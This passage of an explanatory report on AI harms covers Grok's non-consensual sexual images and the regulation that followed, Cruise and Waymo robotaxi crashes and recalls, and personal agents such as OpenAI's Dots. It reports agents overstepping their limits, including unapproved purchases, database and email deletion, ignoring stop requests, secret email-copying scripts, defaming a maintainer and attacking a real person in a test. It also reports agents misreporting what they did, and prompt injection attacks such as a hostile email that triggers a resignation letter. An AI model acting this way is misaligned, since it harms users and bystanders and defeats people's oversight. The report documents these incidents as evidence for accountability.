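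British law divides responsibility for these images between the platform and the person who requests them. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that AI images shared on a social network count as user-generated content under the Online Safety Act, so X must treat illegal ones like any other illegal post. But the Act generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one user in private, unless it is pornographic. Ofcom (2026), the UK's media regulator, said in February that it therefore couldn't investigate illegal images made in the standalone Grok service. Since February 6, it has been a crime in the UK to create or request sexual images of real people without their consent.

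### Investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia blocked it a day later. Both restored access within weeks, after X gave assurances about its safeguards. Blocking was the fastest official response, but it cut off everyone who used Grok for other purposes.

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on January 12. It can fine the company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to block the site. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on October 14, with no findings. By then X had fixed a fault in its age checks, after which Ofcom set aside the questions about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content. The UK's privacy regulator is separately investigating whether X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully.

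The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will examine whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok before adding it. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Her evidence suggests that the law already covered the problem. The Commission had not decided the case by early December.

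The EU has fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, not over these images. The US government is backing Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Musk has also accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor X. Any penalty over Grok would probably meet the same objections, although a ban on sexual images of children is about as easy to defend as any limit on speech.

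California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14 and two days later demanded that xAI stop producing the images. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York, alleging that Grok kept making sexual images of her after she objected. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of use required her to bring the case there. Vergnolle cites other lawsuits in which plaintiffs accuse xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails" and of training its model on child sexual abuse material. X has said it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

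These cases could be expensive even if regulators impose no fines. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February, estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million when it filed to go public, according to Clubic.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces the removal requirement.

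The Act would have covered only some of Grok's images. It applies to nudity and explicit sexual content, so a picture that puts a clothed woman in a bikini would usually fall outside it. The removal duty applies to published images, so an image that stays inside a private Grok account doesn't trigger it.

Civil liberties groups object that the 48-hour limit will lead platforms to remove lawful material, because checking a complaint takes time and deleting the image is safer. The Act doesn't require platforms to let the person who posted an image contest its removal. Trump added to those concerns when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was. A right of appeal after an image is removed would protect lawful posts without making victims wait.

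Another objection is that the 48-hour deadline is too slow. If half of a post's remaining views occur every six hours, 99.6% of its total views will have occurred by the deadline. Removal can still stop the picture from turning up in an employer's search years later, but it can't prevent the first humiliation. X's record in January was worse than the new deadline allows. SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on January 15, a week after the sampling period ended.

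Removal also depends on victims finding and reporting the images, as Shultz, Heumann and colleagues point out in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026). They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. Only eight, all women, had manipulated images live on the sites. Many of the others appeared on pages that paired their name or portrait with a link to an undressing tool. A law about removing finished images does little about those pages.

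### Europe's ban on undressing tools

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they offer a system in the EU, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

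Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online on the day the EU's ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but the result shows that the threat of a fine had done little in advance. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading.

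Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce the Digital Services Act against X. But that law leaves a gap, because its strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms and most undressing tools run on small sites, often based abroad. Shultz and colleagues recommend requiring app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they serve. This could affect sites that ignore European fines, since they may still need a way to take payments.

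## Driverless taxis and people on the road

Driverless taxis can injure bystanders. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) later released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's recordings. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines both investigations into a more critical account.

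### The collision, second by second

At about 9:29 pm the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove across the intersection towards a crosswalk on the far side. Times in the table are in seconds, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car is travelling at about 5.5 mph. |
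| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet short of the point where it will hit her. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software orders the car to brake and steer away. |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and a wheel then runs over her. |
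| +1.78 | The car stops. |
| +1.83 | It moves off again and reaches 7.7 mph. |
| +8.8 | It stops for good. |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. At night, people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard, and the car needed about another 1.1 seconds to stop. But Exponent's figures suggest that a driver at the fast end of that range might have avoided her. It calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided her entirely, and a driver who responded to the Nissan's collision in two seconds would have braked 0.9 seconds before contact.

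Software should be able to respond faster than that. Cruise's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path. Koopman also criticises the car's earlier acceleration, which more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane. The software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, but California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

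### How pulling over caused further injury

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a severe collision and stay there. After a milder one, the car would pull over in the outermost lane to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Pulling over made sense because a car standing in traffic can cause a second collision or block an ambulance. Stranded Cruise cars had already obstructed San Francisco's streets, and Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have influenced the design.

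The software estimated severity partly from where the impact had occurred, which it worked out from the object's last tracked position. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, and the car began to pull over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

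That mistake alone might not have moved the car, which was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software classified the spot as an unacceptable place to stop, and the car drove on.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's. The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement and the wheels turned unevenly, which the software treated as a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

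Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends that a car wait for remote confirmation before it moves after hitting a pedestrian. Waiting would sometimes block a lane for a minute or two, a small disruption compared with the risk of driving over someone. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

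Quinn Emanuel correctly stressed that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, who fled. But the Cruise car would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed where it first stopped.

### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on October 3. Quinn Emanuel found that executives planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then answer questions. Poor internet connections probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging to them. Staff did discuss it with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. Journalists saw a shorter video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

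Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and first included it in a report on November 2. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them.

There is reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because the law firm interviewed no regulators and its clients included both Cruise and GM (Smith, 2024). Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

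California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

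Cruise paid fines of $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. These were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024.

### The duty to report crashes

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes that happen while a car's automated driving system is on or within 30 seconds after it was on. At first they had to report any physical contact, however slight. NHTSA raised the threshold in June 2025, bringing it closer to the level of damage that human drivers must report to the police. No similar reporting requirement gives the public comparable harm rates for chatbots.

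The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven, and a crash count means little without that figure. Only Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes enough mileage data for a detailed comparison.

Companies also write their own descriptions of each crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. Separate data on the point of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how the companies framed the events. Regulators who rely on the descriptions could be misled in the same way.

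### Waymo's recalls and investigations

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company has also issued several recalls, which for a driverless fleet usually means updating the software. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars because they might hit gates, chains and similar barriers.

A more worrying recall followed that December, after Waymo's cars had driven past school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. American drivers must stop for these signals because children may be crossing. The recall covered 3,067 cars (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

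Waymo said it had finished updating the software on November 17, 2025, but most of the incidents reported to NHTSA, in which its taxis passed stopped school buses, happened after that date. The agency opened an inquiry into the recall on November 6, 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents were hazards rather than harms. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and comparing them fairly with Waymo would require the number of violations per bus encountered. But a failed fix would be serious even if Waymo's rate were lower, because the company had told regulators that the problem was solved.

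A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, a car at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy it would at 14 mph.

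That comparison assumes the human driver would also have been going 17 mph. The car's fast braking may have spared the child a worse injury, but the car might have avoided the collision if it had approached more slowly. NHTSA is examining whether it was cautious enough outside a school at drop-off time, and the National Transportation Safety Board has opened its own investigation.

In November 2026, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways. The DMV said that three cars had entered construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. The agency called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

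Days later, Waymo announced two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says they covered all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from that problem and was still working on a fix. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the update for this recall on November 6.

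### Measuring risk per million miles

Researchers usually measure the risk from driverless cars as the number of crashes of a given severity per million miles. They compare this with a benchmark rate for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo reports that its cars have 0.67 crashes that injure anyone per million miles, and gives the human benchmark as 3.77.

At a rate of 3.77 per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 1,023 such crashes over 271.3 million miles. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, the total is about 182. That is 841 fewer crashes, a reduction of 82%. These figures count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

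NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to compensate. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would fall to 74%.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tested Waymo's record independently for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Rise of the machines*. They read reports on 977 incidents involving several companies' driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles with those that human drivers had reported. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own result.

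Results for individual cities depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Under-reporting explains only part of the gap. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Busy districts usually have more crashes, so the Teoh benchmark may understate how often human drivers crash where Waymo operates. Even so, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco, compared with Waymo's figure of 90%. For crashes of all severities, they found a reduction of only 35% there.

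Another complication is that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

Human benchmarks also include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. This is a fair comparison for judging whether Waymo makes today's roads safer, but a sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than even a stricter benchmark, drivers of newer cars, over about 25 million miles.

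### Why fatal crashes are hard to compare

Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or once every 45 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. At the human rate it would have had 1.1 on average, but it would still have had none about a third of the time by chance (e^−1.1 ≈ 0.33), so the result was encouraging but weak evidence that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers.

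At the same rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal involvements. Waymo says it still doesn't have enough miles to test its fatality rate properly. Instead, it combines deaths with serious injuries and reports 95% fewer such crashes than the benchmark.

A safety record can mislead when it covers few miles, as Cruise's did. The company described the October collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Human drivers in the data from Teoh and colleagues had one reported crash with a pedestrian about every 12 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have driven five million miles without injuring a pedestrian.

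### Fewer injuries, but different ones

A lower crash rate can hide a change in how people get hurt. Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind.

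These differences fit what is known about human drivers and driving software. Software doesn't drink or fall asleep, which removes some common causes of human crashes. But it can lose track of a person under the car, or continue into a closed lane because it has misread the scene.

Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 that its benchmark implies human drivers would have had over the same distance. If an attentive human driver would have avoided all seven, Waymo's cars would still have prevented 86 crashes overall, but the people injured in those seven might have been unharmed with a human driving. The fact that other people escaped injury would not weaken their claim for compensation.

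Waymo's cars share software, so one mistake can affect thousands of them at once, whereas a bad human driver endangers the people near one car. A successful update can correct all the cars within days, which is impossible with human drivers. The school-bus incidents are a reason to check that an update has worked before treating the danger as over.

Average crash rates can also leave out the roads where a new fault appears. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have not yet driven enough freeway miles. California therefore couldn't use the comparison's 82% reduction in injury crashes to judge whether the cars were safe around freeway construction crews.

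## Personal agents with access to accounts and private data

A personal agent acts through its user's accounts. It can read and send email, fill in forms and buy things. OpenAI launched agents of this kind, called Dots, on September 29, 2026. Personal users at first needed a plan costing at least $100 a month, but OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 plan on December 2, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026).

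### What a Dot can do

Each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. It can connect to more than 4,000 other apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, requests a refund. This requires the Dot to read the user's receipts and write to the shop on the user's behalf.

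A Dot also looks for ways to help when nobody has given it a task. It does this background research with read-only tools, which let it look through the connected apps but not change anything in them (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*).

### Errors that take effect at once

If a chatbot recommends the wrong flight, the user can notice before paying. An agent may already have bought the ticket.

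In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen without his approval, for $31.43 including delivery. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask before completing a purchase, and it acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. The safeguard relied on the model recognising that it was about to spend money. A payment system could instead withhold the money until the user pressed a button, regardless of the model's judgement.

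Agents can delete valuable data. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit, and had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that the data couldn't be recovered, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a planning-only mode.

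The agent's false statement about recovery was a second error, and it could have made the first one permanent. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it scrapped in September 2026 partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). OpenAI's Dots agents run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company says is much better aligned. Users can also follow, stop or redirect a Dot's tasks in an activity view, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026). A log of each step is better evidence of what an agent did than the model's own description, but it only helps if someone reads it.

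Agents can also lose a user's instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and by her account the software summarised the conversation to save space and left her instruction out of the summary. The agent began deleting emails and kept going after she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it.

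OpenAI reported a case from its own training, which Schock (2026) describes in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*. A research model was writing a document about health and fitness when the software compressed its context. The model then searched for a script about vehicle costs that the user had never mentioned. When it found nothing, it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an outside address. In its reasoning, it called the recipient an "attacker", and it continued after seeing the real task again. OpenAI says that the scripts never ran and that no customers were affected, so this was a hazard rather than an incident.

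In both cases, the trouble came after the context was compressed into a summary. A rule that the user states once in conversation is therefore weak protection during a long task. The software around the model can enforce a limit, such as "never delete", even if the summary omits it.

### One permission, several uses

A person who gives an agent access to their inbox so that it can find an invoice also gives it access to messages from their doctor. The permission defines what the agent can access but doesn't record why the user granted it, which the user may have mentioned in the conversation or not stated at all.

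*ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a *Business Insider* report, describes how a co-founder of the AI start-up Plato asked a Dot to organise an office move. He gave it access to his email and told it to see the job through. When it came back with questions, he told it to manage by itself. Over several days it sent about 300 emails to movers, insurers and building managers, sometimes three or four in a row to the same person. When someone proposed meeting at 9:00, it asked whether that meant Pacific time. It also told some of these people unnecessary details about the others.

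The movers complained that they couldn't keep up, and the founder eventually looked for new ones without using the Dot. OpenAI did not reply to *Business Insider*. According to its documentation, a system called Auto-review checks each email's recipient and content against the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety rules before the email is sent. This check should catch a needless disclosure, but it could approve each of the 300 emails individually without detecting that the total was excessive. Classifiers that score each message separately have the same weakness.

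The movers and building managers had not chosen to deal with an AI system. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has noticed the same irritation among his own staff. He says people dislike requests from a colleague's ChatGPT, even for work they would happily do if the colleague asked (quoted in Willison, 2026).

A more serious claim appeared in September 2026, when a user said that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their connected Gmail account without permission (Hindustan Times, *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, 2026). Nobody has verified the claim. The session's log would show whether the user had approved the email, perhaps without reading it. But an agent with general permission to send email could do this, because that permission rarely limits who it can email.

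Signing in to websites raises the same problem over a longer period. A Dot can use saved logins once the user approves, and with the password manager 1Password the model never sees the password. But the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). A user who approves a login on Monday to check a delivery may therefore leave the Dot with access to the account during other tasks on Tuesday. Users can sign it out by clearing the browser's cookies.

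### Instructions hidden in web pages and email

An agent also reads text written by strangers, some of whom may want to control it. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping the agent will follow them. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in the same context. Developers train models to obey the user's request and treat the stranger's text as information, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

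In December 2025, OpenAI described a test in which a user asked the agent in its Atlas browser to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a hostile email in the inbox, followed the instructions in it, and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI had found the weakness by training another AI system to attack the agent, and it updated the agent in response. It also wrote that this kind of attack, called prompt injection, was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people.

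Outside researchers have found similar weaknesses. The security firm Radware showed in September 2025 that a single email could make ChatGPT's research agent collect personal details from a user's Gmail and send them to an outsider. The user only had to ask the agent to go through the inbox, not open the email. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings. OpenAI has also described two flaws that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT Agent, Operator's successor. Under certain conditions, they could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on any site where the user was logged in.

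Nobody has reported a victim of any of these attacks, so on present evidence they are hazards rather than documented harms. But a victim might never find out, because an agent can leak a tax return in the background and still deliver the summary the user asked for.

In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode with stronger protection. *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes it as meant for the small set of users who might need it. For everyone else, OpenAI says in its help pages, as quoted by Xcelcor, that the defences around Dots reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

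### An agent's attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free program that many scientists use to draw charts. In February 2026 he rejected a contribution from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, because the maintainers wanted a human to take responsibility for each change and had reserved simple tasks like this one for newcomers. The agent then published a blog post with his name in the title, accusing him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own status out of insecurity. The agent had searched his past work and looked for personal information about him, and it presented guesses about his motives as facts.

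Shambaugh wrote that he could cope with one hostile blog post but worried about what such an attack could do to someone more vulnerable. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the episode that quoted him as saying things an AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article and apologised.

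The agent later posted an apology. The anonymous person who ran it told Shambaugh that they had not asked for the attack or read it before it appeared, and called the project a social experiment. The agent's standing instructions, which Shambaugh published, were to have strong opinions and not back down. Nobody can check the operator's account, but even if it is true, the operator let software publish claims about real people without anyone reading them first.

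Defamation law would probably have given Shambaugh little help. Much of the post was opinion, which is harder to sue over than a false accusation of a crime, and he would first have had to find out whom to sue. None of the settings that protect an agent's user could have protected him, because he was a bystander the agent wrote about.

### A safety test that reached a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who was not part of the test. The institute reports in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

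The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so a mistake could affect someone outside the test. An ordinary customer's version would have had more protection. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in "An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident" (October 2026).

To test whether the model attacked the maintainer because it thought they were part of an exercise, the Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A model's answers to questions about right and wrong are thus a poor guide to what it will do during a task.

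Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. The improvement may come partly from better behaviour and partly from recognising a test, and the attack rate alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Exposed conversations

People can lose privacy even if nobody steals their money or uses their information against them. Someone who has told a chatbot about an affair or an addiction loses control over who knows about it as soon as a stranger reads the chat.

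In July 2025 the magazine *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about addiction, abuse or mental health. The users had pressed a share button and ticked a box to make the chats discoverable. The pages did not show account names, but some users had typed details that could identify them. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment that had given people too many chances to share things by accident. The company removed it and worked to remove the pages from search results.

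A researcher had by then collected around 100,000 of the shared conversations, according to 404 Media, so removal came too late for many of them. The users had consented by ticking the box, but many probably expected only a friend with the link to see the page, since people seldom want strangers to read about their addiction. *Forbes* reported a worse case that August, in which search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok, whose share button made a public page without warning the user.

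Companies can also expose private material by paying people to review it. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that workers for a contractor in Kenya had watched recordings from Meta's AI glasses that showed people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. In March two American customers filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a large group, alleging that Meta advertised the glasses as designed for privacy without making clear that outside workers might see the recordings. Meta replied that, to improve the product, it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, and that it filters the material to protect privacy.

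Reviewers help a company find and fix its system's mistakes. But a lawsuit brought by the glasses' owners does little for the people they filmed, who were never given terms of service.

Bernard and Hendrix report that a mother and her two children brought another proposed class action on October 13, 2026, over how OpenAI acquired children's data. Eight states sued the next day with a similar complaint, which OpenAI disputes. The harm in such cases is hard to value in money. A child may not be harmed this year by having a conversation stored but could regret it at 25, and courts usually want evidence of a loss that has already happened.

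Agents collect much more information than chatbots because users don't have to type it in. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* warns that agents could create new sets of data about people and keep them beyond users' reach. This is partly true of Dots. Xcelcor found that users can't currently view, change or delete a Dot's individual memories, and that switching off ChatGPT's memory stops the two from sharing information but doesn't erase what the Dot already has. A friend who emails a Dot's user about her divorce has even less control, since she may not know the Dot exists.

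### How well the protections work

When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it reported that the model had made 13 harmful mistakes in 100 common tasks without safeguards. Eight were easy to reverse, but the others included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. Asking the user for confirmation at critical steps cut such mistakes by roughly 90%. In a larger test, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have and failed to ask in the rest, as it did with Fowler's egg purchase.

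Confirmation prompts also protect users only if they read them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but someone who has approved 50 in an afternoon is unlikely to read the next one closely. Anthropic built a classifier to allow safe actions and block risky ones. In the company's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Dots have a comparable check before they act, and users can set their own rules for them, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

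Defences against hidden instructions have improved quickly. When Anthropic tested an agent for the Chrome browser in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new defences and 11.2% with them. Before the defences were added, an email posing as a security notice led the agent to delete the user's messages without asking. By November, Anthropic had cut the rate to about 1% with a newer model, but said this was still a meaningful risk. If ten million people's agents each met one such attack a year, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 successful attacks. Real attackers can also keep rewriting their instructions until something works.

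Narrow permissions limit the damage when the other defences fail. A Dot doing background research with read-only tools can't delete an inbox, even if a hidden instruction persuades it to try. OpenAI also makes users take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. Each limit makes the agent less useful, and people soon tire of supervising, as the founder did when he told his Dot to stop asking questions. Still, it seems reasonable to give an agent access to a calendar first and a bank account later, roughly as Xcelcor advises.

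Lemkin could recover his data because Replit had kept a copy. People can also restore most deleted files, and a shop may take back unwanted goods, but they can't undo an email that someone has already read. Many email programs hold a message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it, but that doesn't help a person whose agent emails the movers at three in the morning. The program would have to hold the message until that person is awake to check it.

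## How harms are found and counted

Some harms never appear in statistics because the people affected don't find out about them. Others leave evidence in different places. A wrongful arrest leaves a police file, while months of dependence on a chatbot may leave only a chat log that the user and the company can read. The table compares the main ways of finding harms.

| Source | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | Who controls the data |
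|---|---|---|---|
| News and incident databases | New or dramatic kinds of harm | Slow or private harm | Journalists and database editors |
| Lawsuits | One person's history in detail, and a company's internal documents | People who don't sue, and evidence in cases that settle early | The parties and the court |
| Complaints to regulators | Similar problems among many customers | People who don't know that an AI system was involved | The regulator |
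| Clinical records | Diagnosed illness and how it develops | People who never see a doctor, and chatbot use that staff don't ask about | Hospitals and health services |
| Companies' scans of conversations | Rare warning signs among millions of users | What happens to people after they log off | The company |
| Tests with simulated users | Safeguards that fail under repeatable conditions | How often real people meet those failures | The tester |
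| Randomised trials | Whether a product causes a change | Rare or delayed harm | The researchers, sometimes with the company |

### How an event becomes a database entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages a harm must pass before it appears in a public incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system failed, and keep a record. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the harms that reached each stage passed it, the database would list one in 64.

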